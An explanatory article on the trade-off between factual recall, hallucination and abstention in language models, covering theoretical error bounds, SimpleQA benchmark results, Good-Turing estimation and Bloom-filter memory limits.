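# Trade-offs between factual recall and abstention in language model training

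## Facts, false claims and refusals: the basic trade-off

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. A model that does this well ends up storing a lot of information about the world, so people ask it factual questions. It may answer correctly, answer wrongly, or give no specific answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Researchers call the last outcome abstention. A hallucination is a plausible false statement given as if it were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

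The obvious ways of reducing this behaviour have drawbacks. Training a model to produce more of what it has learned tends to produce more falsehoods too, while training it to hold back tends to suppress some correct answers. The size of this trade-off, and whether training should favour holding back more, depend on what each stage of training does to the model. Discussing the subject also requires fairly careful vocabulary, because theorists mostly write about judging claims, while benchmark designers write about answering questions.

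### Facts, non-facts and rules

Among plausible claims, a fact is a true claim that appeared in the model's training text, and a non-fact is a claim that is not true. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an invented person, Mia Holdner, whose birthday is April 1. The statement "Mia Holdner's birthday is April 1" is a fact if the training text included it, while "Mia Holdner's birthday is August 29" is a non-fact.

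Some true claims never appear in the training text, and it is not obvious whether to count them as facts or non-facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, adopt a "closed-world" assumption, under which every claim the model has not seen counts as a non-fact. One can equally suppose that the training text contained every truth. Both assumptions are idealisations that favour the model, because they rule out missing training data as a cause of its mistakes. Any remaining mistakes must have another cause, such as a shortage of memory.

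A birthday is an arbitrary fact that no rule lets anyone infer, so a model can know it only by storing it. Spelling is not arbitrary in this way, and anyone who can spell and count can work out the number of Ns in "piano". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. Given millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to label new ones, but no algorithm could do so if the labels were the pets' birthdays.

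A single statement often depends on both kinds of knowledge. For example, someone can use a rule to work out that a woman turned thirty on 1 April 2020, but only if they already know that she was born on 1 April 1990. More generally, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that learning a rule does not remove the need to retain the arbitrary facts to which it applies.

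### Answering questions and judging claims

Most of the numbers below come from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A second language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk counts as incorrect, even if it includes a hedge such as "I am not totally sure". A response that advises the user to look up the answer counts as not attempted.

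Theorists prefer to give the model one claim at a time, which it accepts or rejects. Each claim is either true or false, so there are four possible outcomes. Recall is the share of true claims that the model accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of false claims that it accepts.

A question about a birthday is really a bundle of 365 claims, one true and 364 false, and this is what connects the two descriptions. A chatbot does not go through the dates one by one, of course. But it does assign each possible response a probability, and one can read a probability above some cutoff as acceptance. For a question that has an answer, the outcomes then line up like this:

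| Response to the question | The true claim | The false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepted | rejected, or accepted but passed over |
| Wrong | rejected, or accepted but passed over | at least one accepted |
| Abstained | rejected | all rejected |

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) uses a simpler coding, in which a wrong answer is a false positive and an abstention on an answerable question is a false negative. This loses a little information, because a model that answers wrongly has usually missed a truth as well as accepted a falsehood. The coding also covers questions that have no answer, where every candidate is a non-fact and abstaining is correct.

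Although the outcomes are easy to translate, the rates are not, and a very low false-positive rate can still produce many wrong answers. Suppose a model accepts every true birthday and each false one with 1% probability, then answers with one of the accepted dates chosen at random. Each question has 364 false dates, so the model accepts between three and four of them on average and gives the right date only about 27% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would be right about 84% of the time.

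When acceptance depends on a score, as in the analysis by Xu and colleagues, someone has to choose the threshold. Raising it turns wrong answers into abstentions, but also some right ones, because some facts have low scores too.

Over-refusal, which means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly, is hard to measure. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an over-abstention rate as the fraction of answerable queries on which the model abstains. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, lists a similar ratio that uses human labels to decide which questions should be answered. But if Mia Holdner's birthday was never in a model's training data, the model is right to abstain when asked for it, and a ratio based on human labels still counts this as over-refusal. Measuring true over-refusal requires finding out what the model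 would have answered if it had not abstained.

### Three stages of training

The developer first pretrains the network by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. As OpenAI points out, the text carries no labels for true and false. The network has to approximate the whole distribution of language from examples of fluent text. Those examples may include a person's birthday, such as April 1, but they don't mark the other 364 dates as wrong.

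A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the second stage, developers train it on prompts paired with the responses they want, which can include abstentions. Wen and colleagues describe one project that replaced a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on the edited set. As of 2024, they had found no research on abstention during pretraining, so the published attempts to teach it begin at supervised fine-tuning or later.

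In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes reasoning models trained this way to produce a long chain of thought before responding. OpenAI also gave its main reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting this. Reinforcement learning gives developers the most direct control over how wrong answers are scored relative to withheld ones. Many authors refer to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as "post-training". After post-training, developers choose among candidate models largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks favour guessing because they count only correct answers.

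### Log-loss and calibration

Pretraining minimises log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 5.9 for 1/365. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the losses add up along the text. For judging claims, Guo and Li use a two-sided version. If a model gives a claim confidence x, the loss is −ln x when the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) when it is a non-fact. Confidence of 0.99 in a falsehood gives a loss of 4.6, while a noncommittal 0.5 gives 0.69 whether the claim is true or false.

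A forecaster minimises average log-loss by giving honest probabilities. If it rains on 70% of days of a certain kind, a forecaster who says 70% has an average log-loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for one who says 90% and 0.69 for one who says 50%. Training on log-loss therefore pushes a model towards calibration, which means that the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. For example, it should rain on about 70% of all the days with a 70% forecast. Wei and colleagues measured the calibration of models from 2024 in two ways. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. When they asked a model the same question 100 times, the answers it gave more often were also more often right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency roughly matched the accuracy.

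Calibration alone does not prevent false claims. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates is perfectly calibrated about a birthday it has never seen. If it then picks a date according to those probabilities, it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Good probabilities make sensible abstention possible, but a separate mechanism has to turn a low probability into "I don't know".

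### Two models on the same test

OpenAI's published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller reasoning models, tested without web access, show how much a score can leave out. Both models date from 2025 and are no longer current, but the contrast between them is unusually clear. The last column gives the score in points per 100 questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

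| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini's accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. If each correct answer adds one point and each error subtracts L points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. These scores are equal when 49L = 2, or L ≈ 0.04, and any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

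The same penalty L also determines when a test-taker should answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds the threshold t = L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. At L = 0.04 it is just under 4%, so on these figures o4-mini is preferable only if one considers a wrong answer barely worse than abstaining.

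Both scores in the last column are negative, though, so a program that abstained on every question would beat them by scoring zero. This is an awkward feature of penalised scoring. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on a different set of hard questions with the same penalty of 1, and noted that abstaining on every question would have placed fourth. SimpleQA is also hard by design. It included a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, so error rates on it are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

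In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) retested o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which they call GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. The figures for o4-mini were 20.6%, 76.8% and 2.6%, which moves the break-even penalty to about 0.08. When the researchers added a sentence to every question saying that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini reached under the same instruction, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

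Of the roughly 62 questions in every hundred that GPT-5-mini now answered instead of declining, it got about 6 right and 56 wrong. These are net changes, and the new instruction may have altered other answers too, but as a rough estimate, about a tenth of the abstentions were over-refusals. An over-abstention rate that treats every SimpleQA question as answerable would have counted all 63 abstentions as over-refusals.

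### What "hallucination rate" divides by

The same results can produce very different hallucination rates because authors divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. OpenAI's system card divides by all questions, which gives 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. Jackson and colleagues divide only by the questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 33% and 99%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, uses the second method.

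The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. According to the system card, OpenAI's o3 answered 54% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 46% wrongly, while GPT-4o answered 44% correctly and 52% wrongly. o3 has the lower error rate over all questions but the higher one over questions not answered correctly, practically 100% against 93%, because it hardly ever abstained. More knowledge lowers the first rate, however the model handles questions it can't answer. The second rate excludes correct answers, which makes it a better guide to abstention but a poor guide to how many falsehoods a user will meet. For example, Jackson and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, with 39% of answers correct, which means it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. A few benchmarks, including *KGHaluBench* (2026), leave abstentions out of the total, and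 under that rule gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26 errors in 48 attempts would give an error rate of 54%.

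## Why next-word prediction invents rare facts even from clean data

Pretraining text contains many mistakes, which a model can learn to repeat. But in a 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model trained only on true statements will generally produce some false ones. If the model fits its training text well, it will produce falsehoods about facts missing from that text, and one can estimate how often from the text itself. Their proof compares generating true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

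### The "is it valid?" test

All the plausible statements on a subject fall into either a set V of valid statements or a set E of errors. The training text contains only statements from V, which can include abstentions such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday". A test presents one statement at a time, and the task is to tell whether it is valid. Half the time the statement comes from the same source as the training text, and the other half it comes from E, with every error equally likely.

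A language model's probabilities imply an answer to every item on this test, although the model isn't given the test during pretraining. Kalai and colleagues count a statement as accepted if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Someone picking errors at random would produce each one with that probability. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong.

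Suppose writers mention the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the training text includes only 800 of them. There are 1,000 true claims and 364,000 false ones, so the cutoff is 1 in 364,000. A model that has stored the 800 birthdays gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000, far above the cutoff. It has no information about the other 200 people's birthdays, so it spreads each person's probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those claims gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the cutoff, so the model rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 are 20% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%.

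When the same model writes birthday statements, 20% of them are about one of the 200 missing people. For those people it picks a date at random and is wrong in 364 cases out of 365. Its overall error rate is therefore 19.9%, almost exactly twice its misclassification rate.

### Theorem 1

The factor of two holds in general, apart from two corrections:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

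The error rate is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. In the example it is 1/364, or 0.3%, and it stays small whenever a question has many possible wrong answers. The calibration term δ is the gap between the share of the model's output made up of accepted statements and the share of the source text made up of those same statements. Both shares are 80% in the example, so δ is zero and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%.

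The proof treats statements above and below the cutoff separately. A false statement above the cutoff makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors make up half of the test. Each wrongly accepted statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Below the cutoff, the mistakes are true statements that the model rejects. Suppose these make up 20% of the source text. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output also falls below the cutoff. There are at most |V| true statements there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can fill very little of that 20%, and the rest must be false.

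### Why log-loss pushes δ towards zero

Suppose accepted statements make up 90% of a model's output but only 80% of the source text. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.44, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would bring the 90% down to 80% and lower the average log-loss by 0.044. Kalai and colleagues show that when the multiplier is one, the slope of the loss with respect to it is exactly δ in size, where δ is the gap between the two shares. Whenever δ is not zero, some small change to the multiplier reduces the loss, so training should end with δ near zero if the network is flexible enough to make such adjustments.

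This argument is about where training tends to end up, and it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular model. But the theorem requires very little calibration, since it compares only two totals at a single cutoff.

### Facts that appear once

In the example, the missing share was 20% by construction. Developers can't count the facts that their text lacks, but they can estimate the missing share with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the fraction of items so far that have appeared exactly once. This is because the next item can be treated like one removed at random from the sample. The removed item is absent from the rest only if it appeared exactly once, so the chance of this is the fraction of such items. Statisticians call the total probability of all unseen items the missing mass.

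Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training text, about half of the similar posts a calibrated model writes should be false. They argue that many facts can appear only once even in a corpus the size of the web, because developers deliberately remove duplicates and because in many kinds of data a steady share of items appears once however large the data set grows.

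Their model generates text without a prompt and never abstains. The *Nature* article adds questions and abstentions, and uses a weaker calibration condition. Its singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of training examples. The correct answer to each question is an arbitrary fact, drawn at random.

The central step of the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in the article's supplement, concerns a person whose birthday never appears in the text. Nothing in the trained model can depend on that date, so one may as well imagine drawing it after training has finished. In the "is it valid?" test, the true date and the false date for this person are then both random dates, and no rule can do better than a coin toss at telling them apart. The misclassification rate is therefore about half the missing mass or more, and doubling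 it gives the missing mass back. With at least 99% probability, this leads to:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the exact minimum is 18.9%. With a million examples it drops to 7.7%, because Turing's estimate is less certain in a smaller sample. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.0% on the billion examples. For large corpora, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

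The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose a text contains 1,000 birthday statements, with 200 people mentioned once and 80 people mentioned ten times each. The singleton rate is 20%, even though 71% of the people are singletons. The predicted error rate likewise assumes that users ask about each person as often as the text mentions them, so users who ask mostly about obscure people will see more errors.

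The theorem uses singletons, the people whose birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, only to estimate how many people's birthdays never appear. It does not predict mistakes about the singletons themselves. The model in the supplement memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and all its errors concern people whose birthdays were missing from the data.

### Adding "I don't know" to the text

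Adding abstentions to the pretraining text can lower the minimum error rate over all responses without making the model's answers more accurate. Suppose a developer doubles a corpus of birthday statements by adding an equal number of texts in which someone admits to not knowing a birthday. If the singleton rate was 20%, it falls to 10%, and the minimum error rate falls with it. But a calibrated model now answers only half of the time, and about 20% of those answers are still wrong.

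The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct outputs "I don't know" for each person exactly as often as the source text does. Otherwise it gives the stored birthday if it has one, and a random date if it doesn't. Adding texts in which people abstain therefore makes the model withhold some birthdays it has stored, which is over-refusal, while it still guesses at birthdays it lacks. The writers of those texts abstained based on what they knew, but the model would need to abstain based on what it has stored, which ordinary text doesn't record.

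### Models that escape the bound

Some models never make errors. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the *Nature* article mentions a model that always says "I don't know" and another that only repeats passages from its training text. Both are consistent with Theorem 1 because they are miscalibrated.

A model could state the 800 stored birthdays from the first example and say "I don't know" about the other 200 people. Its abstentions are valid and it gives them high probability, so accepted statements make up all of its output. They make up only 80% of the source text, which gives a date for everyone. The difference, δ, is 20%, and the minimum error rate falls to zero.

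Training on log-loss moves a model away from answering "I don't know". If the model puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss on each missing birthday is 10.5, compared with 5.9 if it spreads all its probability evenly over the dates.

In this theorem, calibration means that a model's probabilities match the text. A model can be miscalibrated in this sense even if it correctly identifies which facts it has learned. For example, a model that abstains whenever it hasn't learned a person's birthday abstains more often than the people who wrote the text. Its abstentions are all appropriate, but they make it worse at predicting the text.

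The bound therefore constrains pretrained models, but later training could do better. OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, and the *Nature* article proposes scoring rules that would reward abstention. Kalai and Vempala point to GPT-4, whose probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, but choosing among four options is a different task from generating text.

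Miscalibration does not by itself stop a model from inventing facts. A model could, for instance, choose one date for each of the 200 missing people and always state it. It would be badly miscalibrated and still wrong about nearly all of them. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) study models that output statements absent from their training text, a behaviour they call innovation. They prove that if true statements are rare and nothing in the text indicates which unseen ones are true, no way of spreading probability over new statements avoids such errors, and only a model that never produces a new statement is safe from them.

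They also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the share that were new, though judging whether a text could be a review is only a loose proxy for judging whether a claim is true.

### Validity and breadth

A model that only repeats its training text avoids errors by leaving out a great deal that is true. Theorists have studied this trade-off in a more abstract setting, where a "language" is any set of valid strings and an algorithm sees examples from an unknown one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that such an algorithm can eventually generate new valid strings, even though in general it can't identify the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showed that for broad classes of languages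 it can't also achieve breadth, which means producing the full range of valid strings. For these classes, a model that generalises beyond its examples will either produce invalid strings or suffer "mode collapse", in which it misses part of the valid range. The result doesn't predict how often a model will get facts such as birthdays wrong. But formal languages can have rules, so it suggests that the tension between avoiding errors and covering what is true extends beyond arbitrary facts.

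### Tests of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 entries sampled from a film database. Each entry listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the share of false entries in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. Small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned on invented biographies.

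The same researchers then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some examples, which made the models overconfident about them. In T5-small, a small model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in fine-tuning cut hallucination by roughly 40%, while the singleton rate stayed at about 28%. But the model's recall stopped improving. Without the repetition, it kept getting slightly better at completing facts but also kept producing more falsehoods.

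This is the trade-off between recall and false claims within a single training run, but the remedy looks fragile. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The GPT-2 experiments also used fine-tuning, whereas the theorem concerns pretraining. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal that published it, so it is not an entirely independent check.

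*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but in chemistry, known patterns make some unseen claims much more plausible than others. If a model's new claims each have a 50% chance of being true, it makes, on average, one discovery for every falsehood.

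Researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. On unseen materials from the same database, models trained with a higher share produced more correct new formulas and more wrong ones. The researchers counted a formula as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded one, so they may have missed some discoveries. Still, training a model to suppress every claim absent from its training data would remove correct inferences along with inventions.

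### Invented citations

The singleton rate does not explain why language models have often invented references. Authors publicise their work, so the title of a typical article appears on web pages, CVs and publication lists, and few titles should be singletons. The invented references do not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but they must have another cause.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to "poor models", meaning networks that can't represent a subject well or haven't been fitted to it well. Their Theorem 1 implies that if no setting of a network's parameters gives a low misclassification rate, the network must also generate errors at a high rate. They illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts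 the next word from "out of" alone. It therefore gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both sentences, and its average error rate across the two is at least half.

Letter counting is a more recent example. Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, and DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". According to OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells out the word first, counts letters reliably.

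The cause of citation errors is less clear. The training text contains the necessary information, since a database of titles compiled from it would be more reliable than the network. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. A network may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to encode many other kinds of information. Such errors can remain even when every fact appears in the training data, and the singleton rate does not indicate how common they are.

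## Why limited memory makes confident false claims the cheapest error

Guo and Li study the errors caused by limited memory when the training text contains every fact. In this closed world, a model only has to recognise what it has already seen. They prove that if the model has too little memory for this and is trained with log-loss, its best strategy is to give every fact a high score and give some false claims exactly the same score.

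### Testing for membership

Suppose a company has issued 10,000 serial numbers, chosen at random from the 10¹³ possible 13-digit strings. The valid numbers are arbitrary facts, like birthdays, and the model must distinguish them from all the other strings.

Guo and Li call a system that performs this kind of task a membership tester. Training turns the set of facts into a memory state, which for a language model is its parameters. Given a claim, the tester uses the memory state to compute a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the claim is a fact. The memory budget is the amount of information the memory state holds about which claims are facts, measured in bits per fact.

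Writing out one 13-digit string takes 43.2 bits. Storing the whole set exactly takes only about 31.3 bits per string, or about 39 kilobytes in total, because the order of the strings doesn't matter. *ChainedFilter* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives a general formula for the memory this kind of task requires, which gives the same 31.3 bits when the tester is allowed no mistakes.

In 1970 Burton Bloom proposed a way to save memory, now called a Bloom filter. It uses an array of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program computes several positions in the array from it and sets those bits to 1. To check an item, the program computes its positions again and accepts it if all of those bits are 1. The filter never rejects an item that was added, but it sometimes accepts one that wasn't, because other items have set all of its bits to 1.

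Bloom's example was a program for hyphenating a dictionary of 500,000 words. Simple rules handled 90% of them, and the rest required a slow search on disk. A filter in fast memory could flag the words that might need the search. A false positive wasted a little time on an unnecessary search, which was much better than hyphenating a word wrongly. In a chatbot, a false positive can mean telling the user something untrue, so the errors a Bloom filter allows may be the more harmful ones.

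### What each bit buys

A filter that must accept every fact and may accept a share ε of non-facts needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Carter and colleagues established this minimum in 1978. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) proves it by counting memory states.

Each state of the filter accepts about a share ε of all strings, and it can represent a set of facts only if it accepts every fact in the set. For 10,000 strings drawn at random, the probability that a given state accepts them all is about ε^10,000. Covering every possible set of 10,000 facts therefore takes at least (1/ε)^10,000 states, and distinguishing them takes 10,000 × log₂(1/ε) bits.

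Each additional bit per fact therefore halves the false-positive rate. With 10 bits per fact, a filter that accepts all the valid serial numbers also accepts 1 in 1,024 false strings, or nearly 10 billion. With 20 bits, it accepts about 9.5 million. By the formula in *ChainedFilter*, it takes about 29.3 bits per fact to reduce the number of accepted false strings to 10,000, so that half of the accepted strings are valid. That is 94% of the bits needed to store the set exactly.

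Guo and Li extend this result from yes/no answers to scores, and to almost any way of measuring errors. They compare how scores are distributed among facts and among non-facts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the share of facts with score x and Q(x) is the share of non-facts with that score, then

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all scores x of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if some facts have a score that no non-fact gets.

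To see why this measures memory, imagine a function that gives every string a random score drawn from Q, the distribution intended for non-facts. The probability that the scores of the n facts happen to look like draws from P is roughly 2^(−n × KL(P‖Q)), so finding a function where they do would take about 2^(n × KL(P‖Q)) random tries. Recording which function it was takes n × KL(P‖Q) bits. The search checks only the facts' scores, so the non-facts' scores still follow Q.

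Guo and Li prove that the memory needed per fact is the smallest KL divergence between any two score distributions that keep the errors within given limits. No tester can use less memory, and some come arbitrarily close to this minimum. The result is exact in the limit where the number of facts grows and their share of all claims goes to zero. For the serial numbers with 10 bits each, the correction for falling short of that limit is less than a millionth of a bit.

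They also prove that if only one pair of distributions achieves the minimum, any tester that uses memory almost perfectly must have score distributions close to that pair. This result makes it possible to work out which errors an efficient model will make, beyond the unsurprising fact that a shortage of memory causes errors.

### The best scores under log-loss

Suppose the average log-loss may be at most e_K on facts and e_N on non-facts. If these limits are loose enough, giving every claim the same score satisfies both and needs no memory. Otherwise, Guo and Li show that there is a single best solution. Every fact gets the score

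x* = exp(−e_K)

and a fraction of non-facts gets exactly the same score. That fraction is

q* = e_N / (−ln(1 − x*))

All other non-facts get a score of 0. The memory cost is log₂(1/q*) bits per fact.

For example, if the average loss is allowed to be up to 0.01 on facts and 0.0045 on non-facts, every fact gets a score of 0.99, and so does 1 in 1,024 non-facts. This takes 10 bits of memory per fact.

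No false claim gets an intermediate score, even though log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. This is because memory is used to separate facts from non-facts. A non-fact with a score that no fact has is already separated, so its best score is 0, which incurs no loss. Non-facts save memory only when they share a score with facts. Giving some of them 0.5 would therefore help only if some facts also scored 0.5, and the proof shows that spreading the facts across different scores in this way never helps under log-loss.

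As a result, no threshold can separate the facts from the false claims that share their score. A threshold at or below x* accepts both groups, and a higher one rejects both. Any later procedure that uses only the score has the same limitation. A procedure that also uses other information, such as search engine results, could still distinguish them.

A model could also save memory by forgetting some of the facts. With 10 bits per fact, it could store an exact list of about 3,000 of the 10,000 serial numbers and never accept a false one. But the list does badly if training gives equal weight to the average loss on facts and the average loss on non-facts. The model can't distinguish the other 7,000 valid numbers from false strings, and giving even one valid number a score of 0 would make the loss infinite. The best score for everything off the list is about 0.41, and the two average losses then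 add up to 1.15. Giving every string a score of 0.5 needs no memory and has a total of 1.39. Guo and Li's solution gives a score of 0.999 to all the facts and to 1 in 1,024 of the false strings, for a total of only 0.008.

This huge advantage depends on giving the two averages equal weight. There are a billion false strings for every valid one, so each fact counts a billion times as much as each non-fact. If every string counted equally, the best shared score would be about one in a million, which is the proportion of valid numbers among the strings that share it, and the total loss would be only about 4% lower than with the list. The memory budget determines how many false claims share the facts' score, and the weighting determines how high that score is.

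Guo and Li's result also applies less directly to pretraining than the term "log-loss" suggests, because they analyse a model that learns from claims labelled true or false, and ordinary text has no such labels. The result applies most directly to models trained to judge claims. They tested it on small networks and on a fine-tuned language model, whose scores roughly followed the predicted pattern.

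### The memory-error frontier

Many systems eventually have to turn a score into a decision to accept or reject a claim. If a model accepts a share a of facts and a share b of non-facts, Guo and Li's theorem gives the minimum memory per fact as

a × log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

At full recall this reduces to log₂(1/b), the 1978 result. Xu and colleagues, who include Guo, derive the same trade-off using methods from the theory of generalisation, and put it in a more convenient form. If the scores carry R bits of information per fact, then

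b ≥ 2^(−(R + h(a))/a)

where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is the binary entropy of the recall. It is 0 at full recall and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when recall is 50%. The simplified bound leaves out a term that is negligible when b is small.

With 10 bits for each of the 10,000 serial numbers, the bound gives these limits:

| Recall | Lowest false-positive rate | Valid numbers accepted | False strings accepted |
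|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | 10,000 | 9.8 billion |
| 90% | about 1 in 3,200 | 9,000 | 3.2 billion |
| 50% | about 1 in 4.2 million | 5,000 | 2.4 million |

Giving up a tenth of the facts cuts the number of false strings accepted by about two thirds, and giving up half cuts it by a factor of 4,096. Most of this gain comes from using the memory on fewer facts. A filter that leaves out half of the facts has 20 bits for each of the others, enough for a false-positive rate of about 1 in a million. The remaining factor of four comes from choosing which half to omit, because many more random functions accept some half of the facts than accept one particular half.

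Guo and Li describe a filter that reaches this frontier. It converts each claim into a list of random-looking numbers, then searches for one vector to store that satisfies an equation for the required share of facts. The search would take far too long in practice, so the filter shows only that the frontier can be reached in principle.

A model trained on log-loss can't necessarily reach the 50% row by raising its threshold. If its scores have the optimal form, every threshold either keeps full recall or rejects everything. Randomly rejecting half of the accepted claims would lower the false-positive rate only to 1 in 2,048. Getting close to 1 in 4.2 million would require different scores, which means training the model differently or finding another way to extract what it has stored.

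R measures the information in the scores, and the parameters may hold more information than a given scoring method reveals. A better method could raise R, but never above the amount of information in the parameters. Adding more checks doesn't raise this limit if they all draw on the same parameters.

Xu and colleagues also examine perfectly calibrated scores, for which at least half of the claims scored at 50% or more must be true. Given this requirement and the memory limit, a model with 10 bits per fact that is calibrated over all 10¹³ strings could give a score of at least 50% to no more than about 36% of the valid serial numbers. With that much memory, a model can accept all of them with high confidence only if its scores greatly overstate how likely an accepted string is to be valid.

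### Zero errors and very large universes

According to Guo and Li, eliminating false positives takes unlimited memory unless the model rejects every claim. This is true in the limit of an infinitely large universe of claims, but the exact list of 3,000 serial numbers has no false positives and needs only about 33 bits per number. Making the universe a thousand times larger would add about 10 bits per number. The memory a filter needs for a given false-positive rate doesn't depend on the size of the universe, so the memory it saves over a list grows slowly but without limit as the universe grows.

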